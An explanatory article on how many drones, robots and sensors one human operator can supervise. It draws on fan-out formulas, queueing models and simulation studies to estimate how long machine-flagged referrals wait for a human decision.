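# How many drones and sensors one operator can supervise: workload, referral queues and delay

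## How a flagged case reaches a human operator

Drones, ground robots, uncrewed vessels and fixed sensors now do much of their work without a person at the controls. Software keeps the vehicles on their routes and detects and classifies objects in the sensor data. It can't handle some inputs, such as a blurred image, an image from a damaged lens or conflicting readings from two instruments. The machine can then send the case to a person for a decision. Such a case is called a referral, and any machine that can send one, including a fixed sensor, is called a platform.

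One operator often supervises several platforms. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes robot fleets that deliver goods on college campuses and in hospitals and sort stock in warehouses. Each robot is mostly autonomous, but operators must still step in when something goes wrong. Some watch camera feeds for long stretches, while others respond only to alerts. Armed forces have wanted a similar arrangement for two decades, largely to reduce staffing. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reported that the American military drones Predator and Shadow each needed a crew of two, and that the Pentagon was asking under what conditions one pilot could control several aircraft.

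### Supervising instead of steering

A remote pilot flies an aircraft by watching video and moving the controls, and looking away for long endangers the aircraft. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, define supervisory control instead as setting the starting conditions for a computer, monitoring it and adjusting it from time to time, while the computer "closes a control loop" through its own sensors and motors. This means the computer repeatedly measures, compares the result with the goal and corrects, while the person changes the goal or steps in. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had already applied the idea to semi-autonomous vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it.

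Cummings, Bruni and colleagues divide the work of operating a drone into three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next is navigation, which covers waypoints, arrival times and areas to avoid. The outermost is the mission itself, where someone has to read the sensors and decide how to respond. A looser task, checking that engines, batteries and links are healthy, runs alongside all three. A failure in the inner loop brings down everything outside it, so a person who flies by hand must attend to the flying first and give navigation and the mission whatever attention is left. In the same review, they attribute numerous Predator crashes to violations of that priority. In every multi-vehicle study they covered, the researchers had handed the innermost loop to an autopilot, generally without discussing the choice.

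Referrals belong mostly to the outermost loop. In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) name two occasions for an operator to step in: when the automation is performing worse than the operator thinks it could, or when something has happened that calls for human judgement, such as deciding whether a particular target is the one the drone should mark with its laser. Software now does much of the sorting before such a decision and refers the cases it cannot settle to people.

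### One referral from start to finish

A surveillance drone above a road might detect an object that looks like a military truck on camera but shows no engine heat in the thermal image. The object could be a decoy or a truck whose engine has been off all night, or the heat sensor could be faulty. The drone's classifier, the program that assigns objects to classes, cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

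The drone flags the case if the doubt passes its referral threshold, the level of doubt at which a platform sends a case to a person. A higher threshold sends fewer cases. When two sensors contradict each other, the drone can flag the case almost at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) separates sudden events, such as the loss of an engine or a sensor, from slow decline, such as a navigation unit that drifts. If the heat sensor had been drifting out of calibration for an hour, the drone could have produced poor readings for most of that hour before the disagreement grew large enough to trigger a referral, and no operator could have helped until then.

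Next the drone sends an image, its position and perhaps a few seconds of video. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, treat this step as practically instant over a working radio link. They also consider a remotely supervised car that loses contact when it enters a tunnel. The delay is then the time until the car comes out at the other end or, if it breaks down inside, the time another vehicle needs to drive back within radio range of it.

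The truck image now joins a queue. Cummings and Mitchell write that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when cases arrive close together, the later ones have to wait. In their example, two robots need one operator's help at nearly the same moment, and the second waits until the operator has finished with the first.

A case may sit unnoticed on the screen even when the queue is empty. Whether the operator notices it depends on situation awareness, which researchers usually divide into grasping what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator might see a new yellow marker (perception), realise that it stands for a disputed truck (comprehension), and work out that the truck will be among houses in three minutes (projection). An operator who misses the marker never reaches the other two levels. According to Cummings and Mitchell, operators can take anywhere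 from seconds to minutes to recognise that a problem has started. Overload and boredom both lengthen this delay, so an idle operator may still be slow to respond. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, where one person supervised four drones, lost situation awareness was the largest source of waiting time.

A platform's wait time is how long it needs help before the operator, who may be busy or may not have noticed, deals with it. The wait continues after the operator clicks on the image, because the operator has just come from another drone and has to recover the context: where this drone is, what it was looking for and what it saw a minute ago. Nehme and Cummings count this reorientation as a separate cause of waiting, and note that the delay from switching depends on which vehicles and tasks the operator moves between. Nickerson and Skiena make a related point about cars that need a remote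 driver at traffic circles. The driver needs a little time to build up attention before the car reaches the circle. A planner can allow for that time because the circle is on the map, but could not do so for the truck, which appeared without warning.

Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with a platform once attending to it. Cummings and Mitchell include the time spent working out what the problem is, solving it and communicating the solution. Nickerson and Skiena cite a study of remote driving in which the average intervention took 161 seconds, though they caution against generalising from one study and expect better interfaces to shorten interventions.

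A good part of that time can go into diagnosis. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), five experienced military drone operators watched the technical health of simulated drones. When the display marked abnormal readings as warnings or faults, the operators detected most faults in about five seconds, but they took 13 minutes on average to find the source of a fault. With a graph of each reading over time, they found it in under five minutes in 95% of cases. The information sent with a flag therefore also affects the delay. An operator may need more time with only a still of the truck than with the still and a record of how the heat signal has changed since the drone arrived.

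Finally, the answer goes back over the same link, and the drone has to carry it out. A drone that has strayed needs time to return to its course after the operator sends the command. The drone may also have a time-out, after which it stops waiting for an answer and carries out a default action, such as circling or flying home. Cummings and Mitchell thought that designers could program most vehicles with a fallback of this kind, but expected missions to suffer badly if waits grew unexpectedly. Even a correct answer can come too late, for example when the truck has already left the road.

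### What happens when the operator says nothing

The effect of a missed or delayed referral depends on whether the operator or the computer makes the final decision. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts alone. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues condensed it to six levels, two of which matter most for referrals.

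Under management by consent, the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if a person approves. In the example, the drone's software proposes to classify the object as a truck and follow it. The drone does not follow it until the operator agrees, so not responding has the same effect as refusing, at least for the time being.

Under management by exception, the computer announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. For example, if the computer announces that a drone will follow a truck, then without a veto the drone does so, whether the operator looked at the image and approved of the action, was busy with another drone, or had left the desk.

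If an operator overlooks a referral under consent, the platform therefore sits idle and may lose the target, but under exception the action goes ahead without anyone having judged it. That risk may be acceptable for the sake of speed when the action is a change of route, but when it is a weapon release, the length of the veto window becomes critical. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that crews of the American Patriot air-defence missile system had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution during the Iraq war of 2003. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in that war, killing three airmen. They connect the failure to veto with automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's recommendation without checking it, but they also mention confusing and often incorrect displays and crews who lacked training, so the short window was one problem among several.

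Under management by consent, every proposed action becomes a task for the operator, and with many platforms the tasks can overload one person. Designers may be tempted to relieve the pressure with a time-out. The system still requires consent if the drone holds back when the time runs out, but if the drone goes ahead, the system is management by exception, regardless of how the manual describes it.

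### Three jobs behind "one operator, many drones"

Claims about how many platforms one person can handle often use the same phrase for steering the platforms, assigning goals to a group of them, and judging the individual cases they flag. The usual measure of capacity is fan-out, the number of platforms one operator can control effectively at the same time. A fan-out figure means little unless the reader knows which of these jobs "control" refers to.

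*Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, by Sycara and Lewis, examines how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots, an approach borrowed from computer science. An operator can send ten robots or a thousand to search an area by drawing it once on a map, so the effort stays constant however large the group. This makes it possible to command a swarm, a large group of platforms that coordinate among themselves. Swarms are less flexible, however, because designers fix most of their behaviour in advance and operators have trouble changing it later.

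If each robot flags cases at the same rate, doubling the number of robots doubles the number of decisions. Sycara and Lewis give approving targets and identifying victims as examples of tasks in which each robot adds its own share of work. Adding operators helps because the cases are independent. The work of steering also grows with the number of robots, and it grows faster when the robots depend on each other. If two robots push a box and one gets ahead, the operator has to correct the other, which then disturbs the first.

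One operator may therefore be able to send five hundred drones to search a valley by drawing a single line on a map, but be unable to review all the cases their classifiers fail to resolve.

In experiments, the number of robots one operator can supervise varies widely with the job. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, gave operators teams of 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots in a search for victims. Some operators only steered the robots into new areas, some only looked for victims in the images, and some did both. With 12 robots, those who did both found half as many victims as those who only looked. They explored about as well as those who only steered, which suggests that steering was the bottleneck. Anyone judging from the combined task alone would badly underestimate how many robots' images one person can search.

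The number of drones one operator can supervise appears to depend largely on the job. Porat and colleagues found that one experienced operator could monitor the technical health of up to 15 drones, but only 10 when also using new graphs to trace the causes of faults. In a separate test, ten operators each used three drones to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven gave up before the end. Software aids later allowed one person to manage three drones, but not four, on a simpler task of guarding a building and following suspicious vehicles. These were small groups in a simulator, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The gap between 15 and three is more informative, because the operators had similar military backgrounds and the main difference was the job.

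Cummings, Bruni and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared published figures for how many drones or missiles one operator can control. They found figures from one to 12 and warned that the studies differed in "what constitutes control" and in how much automation helped the operator. The figure of one was for an operator who had to handle both navigation and payload. The figure of 12 came from a study of Tomahawk cruise missiles, which flew and navigated by themselves and needed a person only for high-level decisions about the mission. Neither figure measures how many doubtful images a person can judge in an hour.

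Whether people can review referrals in time depends on the number of platforms, how often each one flags a case, how long a case takes to judge, how many people share the work and how soon an answer stops being useful. Suppose that 20 drones each flag one case every ten minutes and that a case takes 40 seconds to judge. Two cases then arrive per minute and require 80 seconds of work, which is more than one person can do. With ten drones, one person could keep up on average, but a case that arrives behind three others could still be reviewed too late if the truck is about to turn off the road.

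## Calculations of how many platforms fit into one operator's time

Robotics researchers estimate how many platforms one operator can handle by comparing neglect time (NT) with interaction time (IT). In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long an operator can leave it alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. For a platform whose only requests for help are referrals, neglect time is roughly the interval between the operator's answer to one referral and the arrival of the next.

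### The fan-out formula

Suppose that a surveillance drone runs for 20 minutes without help and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention. On a timeline, the operator's dealings with this drone form a repeating block of 1,230 seconds, and the drone itself takes up only 30 of them. The other 1,200 seconds are free for other drones, and 40 interactions of 30 seconds fit into them. With the original drone, that makes 41. In general:

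FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) illustrate the formula similarly in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. If three interactions fit into one neglect time, the operator can manage four robots, and a fifth would make the interactions overrun. They also use robot attention demand, the inverse of fan-out, which is the share of the operator's time that one robot takes. For the drone, it is 30 / 1,230, or 2.4%.

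In theory, better autonomy and a better interface can equally increase the number of drones one operator can supervise. Doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes raises the number of drones to 81, and so does halving the interaction time to 15 seconds.

With 41 drones, however, the operator is busy for the whole cycle, so utilisation, the share of working time in which an operator is occupied, is 100%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once utilisation passed 70%. Keeping utilisation below that level would reduce the number of drones from 41 to 28.

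### Olsen and Wood's test with simulated robots

Neglect time turned out to be hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first tried to measure it without an operator, by putting a simulated robot at a random spot in a maze, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the neglect times in actual use. Videotapes showed that users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end. Users also often didn't trust the robots to work out small problems, so they set short-term goals. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how long a robot was moving while its user was still attending to it.

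They switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, and wrote fan-out as AT / IT. The two kinds of time are related by

AT = O × IT + NT

where O is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also active. A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so O is about 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0, but it then runs for days or months. When O is 1, AT / IT is the same as NT / IT + 1. When O is 0, it gives 40 for the drones in the example, because one of the 41 is always idle while the operator deals with it.

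Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts:

- monitoring and selection: looking over all the robots and deciding which one needs attention next
- context switching: recovering the goals and problems of that robot
- problem solving: analysing the situation and planning what the robot should do
- command expression: entering the command.

In their experience, expressing commands takes up only a small part of interaction time when there are several robots. They expected monitoring and context switching to take longer as the team grew, so interaction time would depend on the number of robots, which is what the formula is meant to calculate. For example, if an interaction takes 30 seconds with ten drones and each further drone adds half a second, the limit is 30 drones instead of 41. Referrals should remove some of the monitoring, because the platform signals that it needs help.

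To test the formula, Olsen and Wood varied the type of robot and kept the controls the same. Users dragged a goal marker for each robot through a partly hidden maze and tried to reach ten targets as fast as possible. Simple robots drove straight ahead and stopped at obstacles, bouncing robots rebounded and tried again, and planning robots found a way around obstacles within sensor range. Eight people competed for prize money with 18 robots each, more than they could keep busy. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of active robots. They couldn't time interactions that took place mostly in the users' heads, so they calculated "interaction effort" as AT / FO. If the formula holds, this value should be the same for all three types of robot.

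| Share of maze filled with obstacles | Robot | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bouncing | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Planning | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bouncing | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Planning | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Fan-out varied sixfold, but the differences in interaction effort were not statistically significant. This supports the formula only indirectly, because nobody measured interaction time itself.

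The formula fitted less well when fan-out was very low. On a smaller screen that forced users to scroll, fan-out for the simple robots fell to 1.12 and their interaction effort no longer matched that of the other types. Users were almost fully occupied with one robot and spent their time entering commands and did very little planning. In another test, slowing the bouncing robots raised fan-out from 1.62 to 4.44 and interaction effort from 2.53 to 3.51. Olsen and Wood attribute the extra effort to monitoring and context switching.

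Researchers can also find fan-out by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. This method measures the benefit of more robots directly, but it takes many runs at each team size. The plateau may also reflect the task more than the operator. In Olsen and Wood's early trials, all the robots started in one corner, and the edge of the explored area was too crowded for many of them to work. They called this task saturation and avoided it by spreading the robots around the edge of the maze.

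### Adding the time platforms spend waiting

An operator can have a light load on average and still keep platforms waiting. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn manipulation tasks with occasional human help, estimates the load from ten robots using measurements of one. On a test-tube task, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help, so ten robots would occupy a shared operator for 31% of the time. According to the paper, such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long robots may wait.

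Cummings and Mitchell added wait time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The waits come from queues and from lost situation awareness. If the drones in the example wait 90 seconds on average, the denominator rises from 30 to 120 seconds and the number of drones falls from 41 to 11. In Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone simulation, including the measured waits lowered the estimates by 36% to 67%.

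When waits are this long, a faster interface that halves the interaction time to 15 seconds adds only one drone. Shortening the wait helps more, but the gain depends on what causes the wait. Suppose that 20 of the 90 seconds come from queues and 70 from flags that the operator has not yet noticed. Eliminating the queues would raise the number of drones from 11 to 13, but getting the operator to notice every flag at once would raise it to 25.

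The extended formula gives a lower number of drones than the number at which the operator runs out of time. With 11 drones and these waits, the operator is busy for only 330 seconds of each 1,320-second cycle, a utilisation of 25%. Cummings and Mitchell count waiting as if it were interaction because the platform performs badly throughout, although the operator may be helping another drone or doing nothing. The formula also needs a wait time as an input, and waits grow with the number of drones, so an average of 90 seconds measured with 11 drones would be far too low for 41.

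Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared both versions with an observed limit. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze within eight minutes. Teams of four to six robots did best. Teams of eight collected no more objects than teams of six, and operators lost more robots with six or eight than with smaller teams.

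The original formula's predictions varied with the team size used to measure neglect time. Operators with two robots had time to micromanage, which shortened neglect periods, while those with eight tended to leave a robot alone until it reached its goal. A planner who measures neglect time in a small trial may therefore underestimate how many platforms an operator can handle. Adding wait time made the predictions more consistent, but they were now below the observed four to six robots, even though Cummings and Mitchell had presented their version as an upper limit.

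### What the formula takes for granted

The formula requires identical platforms that work independently. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and none affects another's performance. For mixed teams, they replace the formula with a test of whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. If each interaction takes 30 seconds, one drone that can be neglected for only four minutes would limit the team to nine drones. The test is cautious because the operator could return to that drone several times in each round.

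Nehme and Cummings point out that the original formula also holds only if requests arrive one after another and get an immediate response, and if the operator always chooses the right vehicle and is never idle while one needs help. With 41 drones, each would have to send its flag just as the operator finished with the previous one.

Finally, someone has to decide what level of performance is acceptable. A robot's performance often declines gradually when it is neglected, so Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues measured the whole decline. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes, and the researchers diverted the students for set periods with a second robot or arithmetic problems. They measured performance as a robot's progress towards its goal as a share of the progress it could have made at top speed. The neglect impact curve shows how performance falls while the operator is attending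 to something else, and the interface efficiency curve shows how it recovers when the operator returns, often after a delay while the operator works out what the robot is doing.

After 30 seconds of neglect, robots with a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity, while those that users steered by joystick, or instructed only as far as the next intersection, were at or near zero. A planner chooses a threshold on these curves and reads off the neglect and interaction times. A stricter threshold shortens the neglect time. If it cut the drones' neglect time from 20 minutes to ten, the limit would fall from 41 to 21 without any change in the drones or the operator.

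Average times also hide variation. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, replaced them with probability distributions for what a vehicle does when neglected and when attended to, how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one the operator chooses. A simulation built on these distributions very closely matched the number of objects that people had collected with two to eight vehicles, though it slightly overestimated how many vehicles the larger teams lost. The simulation needs far more data than the formula.

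Designers still start from the simple calculation. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, used fan-out theory to estimate a fleet size for inspecting buildings, then had six experienced pilots supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones through a mixed-reality headset. Output per drone fell from about 40 inspection points to 38 and then 32, while the fleet's total output rose from roughly 200 points to 480. The site had only 532 points, so part of the fall per drone may have occurred because few points were left to inspect. The pilots' scores on questions about the drones' status dropped from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten. Fifteen drones may be acceptable if the pilot only has to keep the inspection going, but may be too many if the pilot must know which drones are in trouble.

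### Commands to a whole group

All these calculations assume that the operator deals with platforms one at a time. Group commands change the result because one interaction serves many platforms. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the effort of commanding a whole swarm as constant, or O(1), while the effort of commanding n independent robots one by one grows in proportion to n, or O(n).

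If one 30-second command directs a group of 20 drones, the operator spends 1.5 seconds per drone. An operator who could handle 41 single drones can then handle 41 groups, or 820 drones, and more if the groups are larger. Taranta and colleagues report a field experiment in November 2021 in which one user controlled 174 air and ground vehicles.

Steering a group may be easier when the operator can't see its individual members. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Becker, Ertel and McLurkin ran an online game in which a single input moved up to 500 simulated robots at once. Players who saw only the group's average position and spread finished faster than players who saw every robot. Test players had described keeping track of 100 robots as overwhelming.

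An operator who reviews referrals needs the details that such a display leaves out. Suppose that each of the 820 drones flags one case every 20 minutes and that each case takes 30 seconds to judge. Every 20 minutes would then bring almost seven hours of work. If N drones each flag r cases per second and a judgement takes s seconds, the operator can keep up only while

N × r × s < 1

This condition does not depend on the size of the groups. If each drone produces one case every 20 minutes and each case takes 30 seconds, the limit is 40 drones, about the same as without grouping.

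Grouping helps only when many cases share one answer. If fog makes 50 cameras send flags at the same time, one decision might settle them all, but flags for 50 different trucks each need their own decision. Taranta and colleagues had a separate "swarm health engineer" monitor the individual vehicles and resolve their faults remotely, so the ratio of 174 to one counts only the person who commanded the swarm.

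## Calculations of waiting time as referrals grow

Fan-out gives the number of platforms at which an operator runs out of time, but cases begin to wait long before then. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long. Its simplest model has one server, here the operator, who takes cases one at a time in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random and independently of each other at an average rate λ, the arrival rate. An operator who never ran out of cases would finish them at an average rate μ, the service rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. Utilisation is λ / μ, and the mean time from flag to answer, including the review itself, is

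T = 1 / (μ − λ)

The share of cases that take longer than a deadline d is e^(−d/T).

As before, suppose that each platform flags a case every 20 minutes and that a review takes 30 seconds on average. With 30 platforms, 1.5 cases arrive per minute and the operator can finish two. The mean time from flag to completed review is the reciprocal of the difference, which is half a case per minute, so it is two minutes.

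| Platforms | Utilisation | Mean time from flag to answer | Cases that miss a 60-second deadline | Cases answered in time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 40 seconds | 22% | 23 |
| 20 | 50% | 1 minute | 37% | 38 |
| 30 | 75% | 2 minutes | 61% | 35 |
| 36 | 90% | 5 minutes | 82% | 20 |
| 40 | 100% | no stable level | rising towards 100% | falling towards 0 |

Going from 10 to 20 platforms adds 20 seconds to the wait, but going from 30 to 36 adds three minutes. An operator with 36 platforms works almost without a pause, yet answers fewer cases in time than one with 10. At 40 platforms, cases arrive on average exactly as fast as the operator can finish them, and the queue keeps growing because the operator can't use idle moments to work ahead.

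A swarm of 200 platforms with the same flag rate sends ten cases, or five minutes of work, every minute, which would occupy five operators without pause. A single operator would stay within the 70% utilisation limit only if each platform flagged no more than one case every 143 minutes. Even at that limit, the mean time to an answer would be 100 seconds and 55% of cases would miss the 60-second deadline, so limiting workload doesn't guarantee timely answers.

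### Waiting times for radio calls

Saephan and Sadler applied these formulas to measured task times in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (NASA, 2025). In an earlier simulator experiment, 12 licensed pilots each supervised four or 12 air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. The pilots had to radio air traffic control at fixed points on the route, for example to request permission to land. Saephan and Sadler timed 1,075 of these calls, which averaged about 14 seconds. They then ran 1,000 half-hour simulations for each fleet size to find out how often calls would be due.

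With four aircraft, calls occupied the pilot 28% of the time and waited an average of 5.8 seconds before the pilot could start them. With eight aircraft, the figures were 55% and 17.5 seconds, and with 12, 80% and 56.3 seconds. Tripling the fleet made the average wait almost ten times as long. In one simulated run with 12 aircraft, the pilot had to make calls for 11 and a half minutes without a break. With six to ten aircraft, calls occupied the pilot between 40% and 70% of the time, the range that earlier research recommends. These percentages include only radio calls, so a pilot with other tasks would reach 70% with fewer aircraft.

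The calculated waits may be too short or too long. Saephan and Sadler assume that the pilot switches between aircraft instantly, which they call unrealistic and which makes the waits too short. The assumption that call lengths follow an exponential distribution makes them too long, because real calls varied much less. Variation lengthens the average wait because a long task holds up many others. If every review in the drone example took exactly 30 seconds, the wait before a review would halve, from 90 to 45 seconds with 30 platforms. For the 12 air taxis, a more general formula that uses the measured spread of about five seconds gives a wait of about 32 seconds instead of 56.

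### Platforms that stop and wait

The table assumes that new cases arrive at the same rate however many are waiting. This fits a fixed camera, which keeps flagging cases while earlier ones wait. A drone that circles until it gets an answer sends no new cases in the meantime, so the arrival rate falls as the queue grows. Mathematicians call this a finite-source queue.

*Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) includes both kinds of arrival in a model of one operator. A vehicle with an image for the operator to analyse can't produce another image until the operator has dealt with the first, but a new threat area appears on the map regardless of what the operator has finished.

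If each drone works for 20 minutes after an answer and then stops at its next flag, the mean time to an answer with 36 drones is two minutes instead of five. With 40 drones it is about two minutes and 40 seconds, and the queue no longer grows without limit. However, drones do no work while they wait, and once 40 are working, adding more only lengthens the queue. With 60 drones, an answer takes ten minutes, and on average 40 drones are working while 20 wait. With 200, an answer takes 80 minutes and there are still only 40 drones working.

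Some designers want a queue of this kind. Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning*, had robot arms do the easy parts of a task by themselves and stop at steps such as inserting a part, which a person then steered. The aim was to collect as many human demonstrations as possible, so the person should never run out of robots. Their rule for the size of the fleet is

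N ≥ 1 + R_H / R_T

where R_H is the rate at which the person completes steps and R_T is the rate at which one robot reaches the next step that needs a person. For steps of 30 seconds every 20 minutes, it gives 41 robots, the same as the fan-out formula. If the person rests a quarter of the time, 31 robots are enough, because robots queue up during the breaks. A robot arm that waits in a laboratory costs little. On surveillance, 41 drones would each wait almost three minutes for an answer.

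### Slower operators and other duties

Close to the limit, a small change in review time has a large effect on delay. If reviews took 36 seconds instead of 30, the mean time to an answer with 30 platforms would rise from two minutes to six. An operator who slows down under pressure could therefore fall behind quickly.

There is some evidence that load seems to delay the moment when people notice a problem more than it lengthens the time they spend on it. Nehme had 74 people each supervise five simulated vehicles for ten minutes and measured how long they took to react when a threat area appeared on a vehicle's path. In all three types of team tested, people reacted more slowly when they were busy 80–90% of the time than at 60–70%. Results at low utilisation conflicted, with slower reactions in one type of team and faster reactions in another. Searching an image took less time in a busier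 team, averaging 24.4 seconds where people were busy 64% of the time and 27.6 seconds where they were busy 54% of the time. The NASA pilots' calls were also slightly shorter with 12 aircraft than with four. Such short sessions can't show how fatigue affects an operator over a whole shift.

Operators usually have other duties too. DiVita, Morris and Osga (2005), in *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory*, treated a US Navy air-defence operator as a server who takes "vacations". Whenever the queue is empty, the operator turns to something else, such as studying the tactical map, and finishes that before checking the queue again. The mean time becomes

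T = 1 / (μ − λ) + 1 / v

where 1 / v is the average length of a side task. If side tasks take a minute on average, every time in the table rises by a minute. With only ten platforms, an answer would take 100 seconds, although the cases themselves would occupy the operator just a quarter of the time.

DiVita and colleagues compared this model with 33 minutes of work by one operator, who handled 46 tasks. The model gave a mean time of 40.8 seconds, and the observed mean was 40.9. The match is less impressive than it looks because the researchers fitted the distribution of task times to that operator's own times, after a version with a simpler distribution had given 44.9 seconds. They also chose those 33 minutes because tasks arrived at a steady rate, which was not true of the whole scenario.

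A single case may need attention more than once. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a later Navy simulation in which an operator defends an oil platform. The operator sends a vessel to an unknown contact, judges the picture it takes and, if the contact is hostile, assigns an underwater vehicle to attack. The Navy researchers model this as a network of queues in which tasks can return to a server they have already passed. In the drone example, if one case in four came back for another look, 30 drones would create as much work as 40 with no repeats.

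Cases can also expire, for instance when the truck has left the road. If the software deletes expired cases, the queue stays short even when the operator can't keep up. With 200 platforms, ten cases arrive each minute and the operator can review at most two, so at least 80% would be deleted without a review.

### Simulations of one operator

When several of these corrections apply at once, the formulas become unwieldy and researchers use discrete-event simulation instead. The program jumps from one event to the next, such as a flag, the start of a review or an answer, and draws the times between events from measured distributions. Nehme's simulation includes different types of vehicle, flags that depend on earlier answers, the order in which the operator takes tasks, and the operator's delay in noticing tasks, which increases at very high and very low utilisation.

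When Nehme entered the data from the 74 participants, the simulated waits, utilisation and scores fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the real averages for all three types of team, as expected when the inputs came from the same people. In a harder test, Nehme used data from a team of three aircraft and two underwater vehicles to predict results for the other teams. The predictions held for five identical aircraft, but for a more varied team the simulation underestimated how busy people were and overestimated their scores, because they had spent longer on each image and changed which tasks they did first. The predicted wait was correct only because the two errors cancelled out. Times measured with one set of vehicles may therefore not apply to another, even in the same simulator.

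Nehme also tested the model on older data from the task of collecting objects in a maze. The model was more accurate for large teams of vehicles than for teams of two, where operators made extra work for themselves. When it left out the delay in noticing, it overestimated performance with four or more vehicles.

A planner can use such a model to estimate the effect of adding another vehicle. In Nehme's simulation of identical aircraft, adding a seventh increased the number of correctly identified targets by only 2.5% but lengthened the average wait by 32%. Giving slightly more weight to targets than to waits, Nehme recommended four aircraft instead of the five used in the experiment.

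### Many flags from one cause

Even independent flags bunch together by chance. In some of Saephan and Sadler's simulations, the pilot had low utilisation overall but faced long queues, because the calls came in clusters with idle periods between them. Clusters are much larger when the same problem affects many platforms at once, such as fog, jammed satellite navigation or a faulty software update. A power cut in San Francisco had this effect on a fleet of robotaxis.

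If cases always arrive in groups of B, the mean time to an answer is (B + 1) / 2 times as long as for single arrivals at the same average rate. Ten platforms that flag cases independently get an answer after 40 seconds on average. If the same number of cases arrived ten at a time, the mean would be 220 seconds, although the operator would still be idle three-quarters of the time. The last case in each group waits for the nine others, and the idle time between groups does not shorten that wait.

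A backlog clears slowly when the operator is already busy. If 30 platforms each flag a case at the same time, they create 15 minutes of work. Ordinary flags still take up 45 seconds of every minute, which leaves 15 seconds for the backlog, so clearing it takes about an hour.

A larger fleet makes the rate of independent flags more predictable, but it does not smooth out surges from a shared cause. Two hundred platforms that flag independently send about ten cases a minute, usually between seven and 13. A shared cause could make them send 200 in the same minute. A planner who looks only at the average rate over several months would hardly notice such a surge, especially if it happens once a year.

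Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied a remote support centre for driverless cars where such groups occur by design. When a car approaches an unclear situation, it sends its data ahead. Software simulates many ways the situation could develop, and a different person chooses a path for each, so a single request can occupy many people at once. Daw and colleagues proved that when the groups and the staff grow in proportion, the queue behaves like a reservoir that fills in sudden jumps and then drains. The jumps do not even out as the centre grows, so the number of operators must depend on group size as well as average load. They still found remote support substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car. They also note that very rapid bursts of separate requests are much like groups, so the same reasoning applies when several platforms send requests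 for the same reason, unless one answer settles them all.

### Referral thresholds under a review budget

The most direct way to shorten the queue is to raise the referral threshold. If a higher threshold removes a third of the flags from the 36 platforms in the table, the mean time to an answer falls from five minutes to 75 seconds, and the number of cases answered within a minute rises from 20 to 40 an hour. But the platforms then decide 36 more cases an hour by themselves and get some of them wrong.

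*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when a review is worth its cost. If the machine is correct with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c, and an error remains after review with probability r, then review is better when

1 − q > r + c / L

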